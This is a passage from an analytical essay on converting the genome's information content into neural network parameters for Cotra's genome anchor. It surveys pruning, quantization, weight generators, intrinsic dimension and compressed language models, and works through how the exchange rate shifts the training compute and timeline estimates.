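Current language models can realistically have half of their weights removed, though usually with some loss of performance. Beyond that, the results depend heavily on the method. *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (2026) finds that simple methods, such as removing the smallest weights, deteriorate rapidly above 60% sparsity (the share of weights set to zero). In *LEAP*, Mozaffari, Hourri and colleagues (2026) used training to select which weights to keep, instead of a fixed rule. At 50% and 60% sparsity, this improved average accuracy by 2.6 points over the best method that prunes one layer at a time.

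Pruning 90% of a model's weights in a single step makes it unusable. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) reports a perplexity of 6,477 for LLaMA-2-7B after pruning with Wanda, a widely used method. The unpruned model's perplexity is around 5. Alternating between small amounts of pruning and further training works much better. The paper's gradual method had 14 to 25% lower perplexity than the best earlier method when 90 to 99% of the weights were removed. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also improved on previous results, pruning up to 99% of the weights in LLaMA-2 and Qwen3 models.

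These gains are relative to other pruned models, and the best model at 99% sparsity can still be much worse than the original. The case where 10% of the weights survive therefore illustrates the arithmetic, but there is little evidence that a language model can lose 90% of its weights without performing worse. The 50% case is closer to what current models tolerate, and its shifts are small, at +0.4 for the dense count and +0.1 for the surviving count.

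Quantization is generally a safer way to save space than pruning. Singh and colleagues cite a comparison across six small models in which 4-bit quantization reduced accuracy by at most 5.6%, while 75% sparsity reduced it by up to 48%. The two methods can also work together. In *Sparse-BitNet* (2026), removing two weights from every group of four degraded a 16-bit model by 18.8% but a ternary one by only 5.7%. Ternary training already sets many weights to zero, which may be why further zeros do less harm.

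### Pruning and quantization on one scale

Frantar and colleagues measured pruning in the same units as quantization. They trained models with a fixed share of the weights held at zero and asked how large an ordinary model would need to be to have the same error. At 50% sparsity, each original weight was worth 0.871 of an ordinary parameter, and at 75% it was worth 0.622. As with one-bit weights, we can use these figures to calculate how many bits are needed to replace an ordinary parameter.

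The weights left after pruning in these experiments kept their 16-bit values. At 75% sparsity, the values take up 0.25 × 16 = 4 bits per original weight and the positions take up 0.81. Replacing an ordinary parameter therefore takes 4.81 / 0.622 = 7.7 bits, which happens to be close to Cotra's eight. At 50% sparsity it takes 10.3 bits. Quantization to one bit needed only 2.1 bits. Pruning alone leaves a lot of unused detail in the remaining values, so it sets only a loose upper limit on b.

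Combining the two methods gives a tighter limit. Frantar and colleagues left combinations for later work, and *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (2025) extended the approach to them. A rough estimate assumes that the multipliers for pruning and 4-bit quantization can be multiplied together. Replacing an ordinary parameter then takes 3 / (0.871 × 0.923) = 3.7 bits at 50% sparsity and 3.2 bits at 75%. These give counts of 1.6e9 and 1.9e9, or shifts of +0.3 and +0.4. This calculation avoids the choice between the dense and surviving counts because it expresses both kinds of network in ordinary parameters.

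### Networks chosen from random weights

In an extreme form of pruning, the positions of the kept weights hold all of the information learned in training. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) filled a network with random weights and never changed them. They instead trained a score for each weight and kept only the weights with the highest scores.

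A photograph-recognition network with 69 million random weights matched the accuracy of a conventionally trained network with 22 million weights when only a selected 30% of its weights were kept. A computer can regenerate the random values from a short starting number, so only the selection needs to be stored. Recording which 30% were kept takes 0.88 bits per original weight, or 61 million bits in total.

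At 0.88 bits per original weight, the genome would convert to 6e9 / 0.88 = 6.8e9 parameters, a shift of +1.0. But the 61-million-bit network performed like an ordinary network with 22 million parameters, which works out to 2.8 bits per ordinary parameter. At that rate the count is 2.2e9, a shift of +0.5, close to the result for language models with 2-bit weights. This agreement is looser than it looks, because the two networks also had different architectures and the larger one did more computation for each image.

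## Networks built from far fewer numbers than they have weights

Quantization and pruning store something about every weight, even if only a fraction of a bit. If the weights follow a pattern, a computer can store the pattern instead and calculate the weights from it. Researchers have used this method to build networks that take a tenth of a bit per weight, and some that take less than a hundredth. At those rates, the genome's 6e9 bits convert to a count two or three orders of magnitude above Cotra's. If the human brain is treated as a network specified by its genome, the count would be more than five orders of magnitude above Cotra's.

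### How a generator works

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, asked how a genome can wire a nervous system well enough for a spider to build a web soon after birth. Growing nerve fibres find their partners partly through molecules on the surface of other cells, so a genome can store rules about types of molecule instead of a list of connections. Shuvaev and colleagues imitated this by using a small network, the generator, to calculate the weights of a much larger network that does the task.

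Their simplest example recognises handwritten digits. The network has 784 inputs (one for each pixel), 800 neurons in a middle layer and 10 outputs, for a total of 636,010 parameters. To get the weight between a pixel and a middle neuron, the computer:

1. writes the pixel's position as ten binary digits, five for each coordinate;
2. writes the neuron's number, from 1 to 800, as another ten binary digits;
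3. feeds all 20 digits into the generator, which has two small layers of 30 and 10 neurons;
4. uses the single number that comes out as the weight.

The generator does this for every pair. Another generator of the same shape supplies the weights between the middle layer and the outputs. The whole network is built from 1,973 stored numbers, 322 times fewer than it has parameters.

Training alternates between the two levels. The computer trains the large network on 10,000 images, trains the generators to reproduce the resulting weights, replaces the weights with the generators' approximation, and starts again. After 500 rounds, the weights both do the task and follow a pattern simple enough for the generators to express. Shuvaev and colleagues then tested the generated network before it had any further training:

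| Task | Parameters | Compression | Before any learning | Ordinary network, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on each. The method also worked for BeamRider, a video game in which the player shoots down enemy ships. Even when compressed about 3,500-fold, a network with 3.3 million parameters played almost as well from its first game as a fully trained one. The network for a simulated running animal used only 6,092 parameters, and compressing them 4.9-fold barely reduced its performance.

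The generated weights sometimes helped with a new task. Weights from the photograph network cut the training needed to read house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one. Copying all the trained weights did no better, although it transferred 92 times as many numbers. But weights from the digit network slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes. When Shuvaev and colleagues made gravity 50% stronger for the running animal, the generated network adapted faster than a copy of an ordinary one, which had learned odd gaits such as gliding on its back. Compression seems to have removed tricks that only worked in the original setting. On the original photographs, the generated network started ahead but then improved at the usual rate, so compression didn't make learning faster in general.

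### Which numbers to count

If each of the 1,973 numbers takes 32 bits, the digit network is built from 63,000 bits, or 0.1 bits per weight. At that rate, the genome converts to 6e10 weights, a shift of +1.9. Shuvaev and colleagues didn't try quantizing the generators. If 4 bits per number were enough, the shift would be +2.8.

However, these are counts of the weights the generator produces. The generator's own parameters are ordinary trained parameters, which can hold perhaps 2 to 4 bits each. On that basis the genome is equivalent to 1.5e9 to 3e9 of them, however many weights they produce. This smaller count is the right one for Cotra's literal reading, and a generator is the closest existing thing to the small architecture described there. A generator with 7.5e8 numbers would have to achieve 400,000-fold compression to produce the 3e14 weights of a typical neural network anchor, more than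 100 times the best compression achieved on BeamRider.

The larger count is the relevant one if developers have to train all the produced weights anyway, as Shuvaev and colleagues did. Finding their small generator took more data than ordinary training. Their 500 rounds on digits used 5 million images, counting repeats, while an ordinary network took about 1.2 million. For the photographs, each round included ten passes through the whole dataset, or 5,000 passes in total.

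They also found that randomly initialised generators made the nine-layer photograph network impossible to train, because its neurons stopped activating, which left no gradients. They solved this by starting with directly trained weights and gradually blending in the generated ones. In round n, the directly trained weights had a share of e^(−n/20), which drops to 37% after 20 rounds and below 1% after 100.

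Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, trained a generator directly by passing the error signal back through the weights it produced. Their network reads a string of ones and zeros and must report whether the sum of the last n digits is odd or even, for every n from 2 to 40. It grows by one module for each n, and the generator supplies the links between neighbouring modules. With 80 neurons per module, there are about 240,000 such links, while a generator of the kind they describe has around 3,000 parameters, a number that hardly changes as the task gets harder.

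Much of that saving comes from repetition. The generated links were nearly the same from one module to the next, whereas directly trained links did not resemble each other. Brains also have repeated structures, such as the similar columns of cells found in many regions, so this kind of saving is biologically plausible. But remembering 40 binary digits is a toy task whose repetitive structure suits a generator.

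### Training in a few directions

Another way to build a network from few numbers is to limit how training can change the weights. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, wrote a network's weights as

weights = random start + R × z,

where z is a short list of d trained numbers and R is a fixed random matrix that spreads them over all the weights. Training can then move the weights in only d directions. A computer can regenerate the random start and R from two seeds, so it has to store little more than z.

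They illustrate the idea with a puzzle in which 1,000 numbers have to satisfy ten conditions: the first hundred must add up to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on. There are 1,000 numbers to choose but only ten things to get right, and ten random directions are enough to solve it. For a neural network, they raised d until performance reached 90% of that of an ordinary network, and called this value the intrinsic dimension. The last column below assumes 32 bits for each trained number:

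| Task | Weights | Intrinsic dimension | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 199,210 | 750 | 0.12 |
| Atari Pong | 1,005,974 | 6,000 | 0.19 |
| Small colour photographs | 656,810 | 9,000 | 0.44 |
| Small colour photographs, convolutional network | 62,006 | 2,900 | 1.5 |
| Digits with random labels | 959,610 | 190,000 | 6.3 |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 | over 12.8 |

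At the digit network's ratio, the genome converts to 5e10 parameters, 1.8 orders of magnitude above Cotra's figure. But the ImageNet network needed more than 40% as many directions as it had weights. At 12.8 bits per weight, the genome converts to 4.7e8 parameters, slightly below Cotra's figure. So this increase can disappear when a task is hard and the network isn't much larger than it needs to be.

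Bits per weight is also a poor measure here because it depends on how oversized the network is. Across 20 networks trained on digits, size varied by a factor of 24 but intrinsic dimension by a factor of only 1.33. Doubling the number of weights would therefore roughly halve the bits per weight and double the implied parameter count, without changing what the network can do. A fairer comparison is with the smallest ordinary network that performs equally well. To make it, Li and colleagues trained 1,000 small networks on digits. Fully connected networks still needed more parameters than the number of random directions required, but the best convolutional networks, whose layout suits images, came close to that number. Most of the reduction in parameters therefore disappears when the comparison is with a well-designed ordinary network.

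*Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (2021) cut the number of directions by another factor of ten, at almost full accuracy, by choosing them from an analysis of a training run instead of at random. However, these directions can't be regenerated from a seed, and each is as long as the list of weights, so storing them would take far more space than they save. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) adds that the measured intrinsic dimension depends on the training method and the tolerated error. In its experiments, sparse networks often reached low error with fewer trained numbers than random directions required.

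The smallest counts come from adjusting a model that has already been trained. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) reports that training only 200 numbers to adapt the language model RoBERTa to MRPC, a test of recognising paraphrases, gave 90% of the performance of full training. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports raising a 7.6-billion-parameter model's score on school arithmetic problems from 76% to 91% by training 13 numbers, or 208 bits, with rewards for correct answers. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions reached only 83%.

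Dividing 208 bits by 7.6 billion weights would give an absurd rate, because the model already held nearly all of its information. Like the DNA that differs between humans and chimpanzees, the 13 numbers describe a change to something that already existed. They are more relevant to Cotra's other reading of the anchor, in which an ordinary network learns most things from short examples and needs only a few long ones. If rewards can teach an already trained network a useful skill in a few hundred bits, it may have little left to learn from long examples. The evidence for this is thin, because Morris and colleagues note that the model may have seen similar problems in its earlier training, so the 13 numbers may have brought out an ability it already had.

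### Language models compressed for generalization bounds

The most heavily compressed language models come from work on generalization bounds, which are mathematical guarantees about how well a model will do on data it hasn't seen. The guarantee is stronger when the model fits into fewer bits, so researchers compressed models far more than any practical use requires.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters in this way. They started from random weights, changed some of the weight matrices only by adding products of two thin matrices, and restricted changes in the thin matrices to between 5,000 and 200,000 random directions. They rounded each trained number to one of 11 or 17 values. Seventeen values take log2(17) = 4.1 bits, so the trained numbers in even the largest version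 take only about 820,000 bits, or 0.007 bits per weight in the model. At that rate the genome converts to 9e11 parameters, a shift of +3.1.

The compressed model predicted text far worse than the original. It needed 10.53 bits to record each token of new text instead of 4.35, which is a perplexity of about 1,500 instead of 20, and its writing was often ungrammatical. A simple table that predicts each token from the previous one has a guaranteed error of about 10.5 bits on the same collection of web text (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*). So the model with the 0.007-bit rate had learned roughly as much as such a table.

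The 2024 paper based the guarantee on the number of tokens in the training data instead of the much smaller number of documents. This allowed larger files, and random directions stopped being useful. For a GPT-2-sized model, the best guarantee was 10.02 bits per token with random directions and 7.65 without them. The method also gave meaningful guarantees for models that write good text, including some as large as LLaMA-2-70B, quantized to 2 bits per weight. At 2 bits per weight, the genome converts to 3e9 parameters (+0.6), close to the results for ordinary quantization.

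Lotfi and colleagues also trained small models on number sequences, some produced by short formulas and others random. As they quantized the models more heavily, the models lost the random sequences much faster than the formula-based ones. If the genome mostly holds rules, this result suggests that a network could represent them at a lower rate than the capacity measured on random data.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to compress a model by recording how to train a copy of it. A student model generates passages of text, a teacher model that is learning from real text selects one, and the student trains on that passage. This repeats until the student closely matches the teacher. Anyone with the untrained student and the same random seed can regenerate the passages, so only the teacher's selections need to be recorded. Where the student's predictions already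 closely match the teacher's, one of the first passages is suitable, so recording the selection takes very few bits.

The length of this record depends on how much the student learned rather than on the student's size. For language models trained with the usual balance of data and parameters, the record was about 1 bit per parameter, so the genome corresponds to 6e9 parameters (+0.9). Among models with the same error, the larger ones had much shorter records, so using a larger network could again lower the bits per weight.

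| Network | Bits per weight | Implied parameter count (P) | Shift (OOM) | Performance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B, quantized | 2 | 3e9 | +0.6 | Small enough for good text |
| Language models, requential coding | about 1 | 6e9 | +0.9 | Slight |
| Digits, random directions | 0.12 | 5e10 | +1.8 | A tenth of its accuracy |
| Digits, generator | 0.1 | 6e10 | +1.9 | 94% correct instead of 98% |
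| GPT-2, random directions | 0.007 | 9e11 | +3.1 | Most of its language ability |

Large shifts appear only for simple tasks or badly damaged models. For language models that still work, the shift is less than one order of magnitude.

### The brain as the limiting case

The brain seems to be an exception. It does much harder tasks than recognising digits, with at most 6e-5 bits of DNA per synapse if it has 1e14 synapses, or 6e-6 if it has 1e15. Using these rates for b gives 1e14 to 1e15 parameters, a shift of +5.1 to +6.1 orders of magnitude, which makes the genome anchor as large as the neural network anchors, which centre on 3e14.

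The calculation is circular, however. With 1e14 synapses, it is

P = B / (B / 1e14) = 1e14.

The size of the genome cancels out of the calculation, so the answer would be the same if only a tenth of the DNA counted. The answer depends only on the assumption that a model needs one parameter for each synapse, which is close to the starting point of the neural network anchors.

Neuroscientists treat the same gap as a compression problem. Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that listing the connections of the human cortex would take at least 1e15 bits, five or six orders of magnitude more than the genome can hold. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the mismatch at six or more orders of magnitude. Recording only the connections that exist would still take about 260 terabytes, so sparse wiring doesn't close the gap. A press release on SciTechDaily puts the implied compression at 400,000-fold, which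 happens to match the ratio between Cotra's two central parameter counts.

A generator could be small enough in principle. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that the length of each neuron's label grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. Ten binary digits are enough to give 800 neurons distinct labels, and 34 are enough for the 1e10 neurons of the cortex. But the wiring may not follow rules simple enough for a small generator to express.

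### Experience and chance

Much of the brain's wiring probably doesn't come from the genome. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) argues that inherited information cannot fully pre-wire a nervous system, so learning has to supply the rest. Byrnes's objection rests on the same point, and it would be wrong to credit the genome with compressing what an adult has learned. The networks of Shuvaev and colleagues compare better with a newborn's brain than with an adult's, because they were tested on what they could do before learning.

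Experience may not account for all of the detail either. If each of 1e14 synapses held 2 bits, a person would have to store 200,000 bits every second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years. It seems more likely that many synapses duplicate each other's information or have exact strengths set by chance. *The Genomic Code* (2024) compares the genome to a generative model, a program that produces varied examples of a type rather than copies of one original. On that view, the genome narrows the range of possible brains, and random events during growth determine which one develops. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* uses the term "stochastic genomic bottlenecks" for artificial versions, in which the generator gives the probabilities of different weights and the computer draws the weights at random. A model needs no trained parameters to imitate connections set by chance, since a random number generator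 can supply them.

The rate should therefore include only the wiring that the genome determines. If that is 1% of the synapses, or 1e12, the rate is 0.006 bits per synapse and the shift is +3.1, two orders of magnitude less than before. Nobody knows the true share. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) concludes from the size of the gap only that development must follow orderly rules and can't work from a "look-up table".

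### Short descriptions that are slow to use or hard to find

Describing a network with fewer numbers doesn't reduce the computation needed to run it. Li and colleagues note that a network trained in a few directions takes as long to run as any other of its size, because the computer still has to multiply by every weight. A generator adds the work of producing the weights. For the digit network, this takes about as much arithmetic as classifying 900 images, which hardly matters if it happens once. Diamond, writing for Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, reports Shuvaev's suggestion that a phone could run a large language model by unfolding it one layer at a time. That would save memory, but the phone would have to unfold a discarded layer again each time it needed it.

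Other descriptions take much longer to unpack. To rebuild a model from Qiu and colleagues' record, a computer has to repeat the student's entire training. Making the record can be even harder. One standard method has to try about 2^k proposals to find the right one for a k-bit message, or about 1e15 for a 50-bit message. Splitting the message into smaller blocks is faster but makes the record longer. Qiu and colleagues avoided the problem by calculating the record's length without producing the record.

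The difficulty of finding a short description matters most for the anchor, which assumes that learning a small number of parameters takes correspondingly few examples. In Qiu and colleagues' method, the teacher still has to learn from real text in the normal way, and producing the short record takes additional work. Evolution had no gradients to guide it and, as Shuvaev and colleagues point out, succeeded by testing huge numbers of individuals in parallel over hundreds of millions of years. Evolution found a compact genome, but that doesn't establish whether researchers could find an equivalent generator with far less effort.

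### Information the environment supplies

The genome may also be less of a bottleneck than its size suggests, because the environment can supply information the genome doesn't store. A newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees, which is nearly always its mother. As in Marblestone's example of spiders, the genome needs to encode only a simple rule, yet almost every gosling forms a detailed memory of its mother.

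Shuvaev and colleagues give a similar example from rats. Some neurons in a rat's brain fire only when the animal is in a particular place. These responses appear the first time a pup explores outside the nest, so the ability to form a map is innate, but the map's contents come from the surroundings. A more speculative possibility is that a genome could, in principle, also contain instructions to copy a circuit after it has learned something and use the copy elsewhere in the brain. A few bits could then specify a very complicated result.

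The genome needs to hold only the information required to build the brain given the environment, which can be far less than a complete description of the brain. It can leave out only what the environment reliably supplies. A gosling that hatches in front of a person instead of its mother, for example, will follow the person. No environment would help a genome specify an arbitrary string of digits.

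The 6e9 bits of DNA in the human genome may correspond to more than 6e9 bits of finished ability. A model that had to store all of that ability in its weights would then need more parameters than the genome's size suggests, unless it could learn the missing part from its surroundings, as an animal does. But the genome anchor treats a lifetime as a single training example, so developers would have to provide those surroundings in every example.

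## How much the conversion changes the compute estimate

If each parameter stands for one bit of DNA instead of eight, the model has eight times as many parameters. Under Cotra's assumptions, it then costs about five times as much to train. She calculated the cost as

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second and H is the horizon length in subjective seconds, so one training example takes F × H operations. K × P^α is the number of examples needed to train a model with P parameters. Cotra's central values were K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. With that exponent, doubling the parameter count multiplies the number of examples by 2^0.8, or about 1.7.

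In an ordinary neural network, adding parameters also increases the compute needed for each example, because the new parameters take part in the calculation. Cotra noted that for the neural network anchors, raising F by one order of magnitude therefore raises training compute by about two. The genome anchor bases F on the brain and P on the genome, so changing the conversion rate changes the number of examples but not the compute needed for each one. This holds for both of Cotra's readings, because P determines the number of long examples even if the network that trains on them is much larger.

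### Checking the formula against the published median

Cotra's central value for F is 1e16, and an average horizon of five subjective years is about 1.6e8 seconds. One example therefore costs 1.6e24 FLOP, about five times as much as the entire training of GPT-3. Dividing her median of 3e33 FLOP by this cost gives the number of examples:

3e33 / 1.6e24 ≈ 1.9e9,

or 2.5 per parameter. But her scaling law gives 1,700 × (7.5e8)^0.8 ≈ 2.1e10 examples, or 28 per parameter, and a total cost of 3.4e34 FLOP.

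The central inputs give a compute estimate 11 times higher than the published median. Some of this gap may arise because Cotra multiplied probability distributions rather than single numbers, and the median of a product can differ from the product of the medians when the distributions are skewed or correlated. The gap, at 1.1 orders of magnitude, is larger than the effect of switching from bytes to bits.

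The discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison between exchange rates, because F, H and K cancel out:

new cost / old cost = (new P / old P)^α.

A shift of x orders of magnitude in P therefore moves the cost by α times x. The table applies this to three of the shifts from earlier sections and to the ranges Cotra allowed for P and H:

| Change | Shift in cost, α = 0.8 (OOM) | Shift in cost, α = 1 (OOM) |
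|---|---|---|
| Whole genome, 2 bits per parameter (P +0.6) | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Whole genome, 1 bit per parameter (P +0.9) | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| A tenth of the genome, 8 bits per parameter (P −1) | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Cotra's range for P (±3) | ±2.4 | ±3.0 |
| Cotra's range for H (1 to 32 years) | ±0.75 | ±0.75 |

Starting from 3e33 FLOP with α = 0.8, the first three rows give 9e33, 1.6e34 and 5e32 FLOP. Each shift is about as large as the uncertainty in H on one side, and at most a third of the uncertainty in P. Treating the exchange rate as a separate source of error would hardly widen Cotra's range, because independent errors partly cancel. Combining an extra ±1 order of magnitude with her ±3 gives √(3² + 1²), or about ±3.2 orders of magnitude.

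### Later measurements of the exponent

In 2022, DeepMind found that the number of training tokens should grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters, which means α = 1 (nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*). It had trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and data. It then tested the rule by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same amount of computation and four times as much data.

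Jacob Hilton, a commenter on the post, calculated how this changes Cotra's forecast. If a transformative model is 100,000 times larger than current models, raising α from 0.8 to 1 multiplies the compute needed to train it by 100,000^0.2, or 10.

The genome anchor mostly avoids this increase because its 7.5e8 parameters are within the range of model sizes that DeepMind trained. At Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, a model of this size needs 1.5e10 examples, slightly fewer than the 2.1e10 from Cotra's law. The two rules agree at about 4.4e9 parameters. For the 3e14 parameters of a typical neural network anchor, Chinchilla's rule requires nine times as many examples as Cotra's. So the higher exponent makes the genome anchor somewhat more sensitive to the exchange rate without changing its starting compute estimate much.

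Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, thought the discovery should bring transformative AI closer, because it showed developers how to get the same performance from less computation. Nostalgebraist agreed, but pointed out that Cotra's formula gives the opposite result. The formula fixes the model's size by comparison with the brain, so it can't account for a discovery that makes smaller models work as well as larger ones. The genome anchor has the same limitation, because it bases the parameter count on the length of the genome, which better training methods don't change. Nostalgebraist also noted that Cotra had already given substantial probability to exponents of 1 and above.

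Language models learn from every token, whereas the genome anchor assumes training by success or failure over long periods. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) is closer to this kind of training. It describes experiments on video games and on a toy task with handwritten digits, and reports how the best model size grows with the amount of computation. If size grows as computation to the power m, and computation is proportional to size times data, then

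α = 1/m − 1.

The measured values of m ranged from about 0.4 to 0.8, so α ranged from 1.5 down to 0.25. An eightfold increase in parameters would raise the training compute by 1.4 orders of magnitude at α = 1.5 and by 0.2 at α = 0.25. According to the paper, the exact values should not be relied on, partly because some of the larger models hadn't trained for long enough, and careful measurements might give m = 0.5 for every task, which corresponds to α = 1.

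Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* also treats α = 1 as more likely than not, citing Chinchilla and several theoretical results. Measured exponents vary widely, though, and researchers dispute how well classical learning theory applies to deep networks. An exponent of 1 now seems a better default than 0.8, and switching to it adds at most 0.2 orders of magnitude to the size of the shifts in the first three rows of the table.

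### Inputs that matter more than the exchange rate

The coefficient K varies greatly between tasks. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the strategy game Dota 2 and the digit task had very similar exponents, but a model of a given size had to train about 2,000 times longer on Dota 2 to make the best use of computation. This difference, 3.3 orders of magnitude, is several times the effect of switching from bytes to bits. Cotra based K mainly on language models, and K could be very different for a task that takes subjective years.

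Multiplying by H may also overstate the cost of long tasks. In the digit experiments, the number of samples needed to reach 99% accuracy was approximately

a + b × h,

where h is the number of steps over which the training algorithm assigns credit for a reward. The first term comes from the difficulty of the task itself, and the second from uncertainty about which action earned the reward. Suppose that a is 1 million samples and b is 10,000. A one-step task then needs 1.01 million samples and a thousand-step task needs 11 million. Simple proportionality would predict about a billion for the longer task, some 90 times too many.

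*The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, which discusses the paper, adds a complication in the other direction. The digit task gave frequent rewards, but tasks with rare rewards could need much more data. The experiments also assumed that each step was independent of the last, so the network never had to explore to find a reward.

Developers can reduce the average horizon further by teaching most skills through short examples. Cotra illustrated this with horizons from one second to a billion seconds, each ten times longer than the last. A fraction q of the examples have the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder have the next shortest, and so on. If q is 0.2, the average horizon is 4.4 subjective years, close to her value for the genome anchor. Raising q to 0.8 shortens the average to 15 minutes and reduces training compute by five orders of magnitude. Epoch concluded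 that such savings are so hard to estimate that horizon length is too uncertain for quantitative forecasts.

A more fundamental problem is that P may be the wrong measure of model size. In one set of game experiments, researchers made networks wider, and in another they made them deeper. The best sizes differed considerably when measured in parameters, but were much more similar when measured in FLOP per forward pass (one run of the network from input to output). Part of the difference arose because the count for the deeper networks left out a final layer that could hold up to 90% of the parameters but accounted for at most 2% of the computation. Even so, the paper suggests using FLOP per forward pass to compare models that do very different amounts of computation per parameter.

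The genome anchor's model is an extreme case, with some 13 million operations per parameter per subjective second. If its data needs follow computation rather than parameters, they would be similar to those of an ordinary network with 3e14 parameters. The number of examples would then rise by a factor of

(3e14 / 7.5e8)^0.8 ≈ 30,000,

and the training cost would rise to about 9e37 FLOP, close to Cotra's median for the long-horizon neural network anchor. The exchange rate would no longer matter, because P would have no effect on the cost.

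### Whether data needs follow parameters or information

A different exchange rate spreads the same genomic information over a different number of parameters. It's not obvious that this should change how much data the model needs. Chinchilla's rule describes what happens when a developer increases both parameters and data to get a better model. The conversion is instead an estimate of how many parameters could hold a fixed, required ability.

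When the target performance is fixed, a larger network can need less data. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* extrapolates from results on the game StarPilot and estimates that a network of unlimited width would need about half as many interactions with the game as the largest real network to reach the same performance. If the genome anchor's model behaved this way, a count of 6e9 parameters instead of 7.5e8 could reduce the number of examples, while the compute per example would stay the same because F is fixed. The rule that compute shifts by α times x would then have the wrong sign.

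Learning theory offers a way to estimate the number of examples from the information content alone. Suppose that L bits are enough to describe any model the developer might choose, so there are at most 2^L models. Each model either succeeds or fails on each training example. For a model chosen in advance, the failure rate on n independent examples should be close to its true failure rate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the true rate exceeds the observed rate by more than e:

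probability ≤ exp(−2ne²).

But training chooses the model after seeing how it does on the examples, so it may pick one that was merely lucky. The chance that at least one of the 2^L models was this lucky is at most

2^L × exp(−2ne²).

To keep this chance small, 2ne² has to exceed L × ln 2. This gives

n = L × ln 2 / (2e²).

The formula leaves out a small term for how confident the developer wants to be. For a genome with L = 6e9, the numerator is about 4 billion, and reducing the chance of failure to one in a million adds only 14. With e = 0.1, the result is

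n = 6e9 × 0.693 / 0.02 ≈ 2e11 examples.

With that many examples, a model that fails on 20% of its training examples will almost certainly fail on at most 30% of new ones.

This calculation does not depend on the exchange rate between bits and parameters. A model with 7.5e8 parameters of eight bits each and a model with 6e9 parameters of one bit each both have L = 6e9, so the same guarantee applies to both. But n is directly proportional to the amount of genomic information. Counting only the functional tenth of the genome reduces n to 2e10, which happens to be about what Cotra's scaling law gives for 7.5e8 parameters.

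The agreement is a coincidence, because the result also depends on the choice of e. Halving e to 0.05 quadruples the number of examples, and doubling it to 0.2 quarters the number. At Cotra's estimate of the compute per example, 2e11 examples would take 3.3e35 FLOP, two orders of magnitude above her median.

The bound gives a number of examples that is enough even in the worst case, and real networks often need far fewer. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, or 2.8e12 bits at 16 bits each. For e = 0.1, the formula gives about 1e14 examples, more than 300 times the 300 billion tokens that OpenAI trained it on. Even at two bits per parameter, the formula gives 1.2e13 examples, about 40 times the number of tokens. This comparison is approximate, since neighbouring tokens aren't independent and a language model's predictions aren't simply right or wrong. But GPT-3 worked well with far fewer examples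 than the bound gives.

One reason for the gap is that the bound covers the worst case among all 2^L models, while training tends to find models that follow simple patterns. A shorter description gives a stronger guarantee, as with the compressed language models in the previous section. The bound also doesn't provide a way to find a good model. A developer can't test 2^6,000,000,000 candidates one by one, and a training method that searches inefficiently may need more examples than the bound implies.

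A model that learns only from success or failure gets at most one bit from each example, so it needs at least 6e9 examples to determine all 6e9 bits of a genome. That is about three times the 1.9e9 examples implied by Cotra's median. Determining only the functional tenth of the genome would take at least 6e8 examples, well under 1.9e9. The model could need fewer examples than these limits if it also learned from what it observes during each five-year example, or if many different genomes worked equally well.

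### What the shifts mean in years

The delay caused by a higher training compute requirement depends on how fast effective compute grows. Effective compute is the computation available for training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's forecast and a 2023 update by Tom Davidson had it growing by a factor of 3.6 a year. The actual factor was 10.7, according to data from Epoch AI.

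| Shift in P (OOM) | Change in date at 3.6× a year | Change in date at 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|
| +0.6 | 0.9 to 1.1 years later | 0.5 to 0.6 years later |
| +0.9 | 1.3 to 1.6 years later | 0.7 to 0.9 years later |
| −1 | 1.4 to 1.8 years earlier | 0.8 to 1.0 years earlier |

The lower figure in each range uses α = 0.8 and the higher uses α = 1. The ranges are changes to the date implied by the genome anchor alone, which had a weight of 10% in Cotra's forecast. Moving that anchor by 0.9 orders of magnitude would move the weighted average of the anchors (on a logarithmic scale) by less than 0.1. That corresponds to a delay of one or two months, although the median date might move by a slightly different amount.

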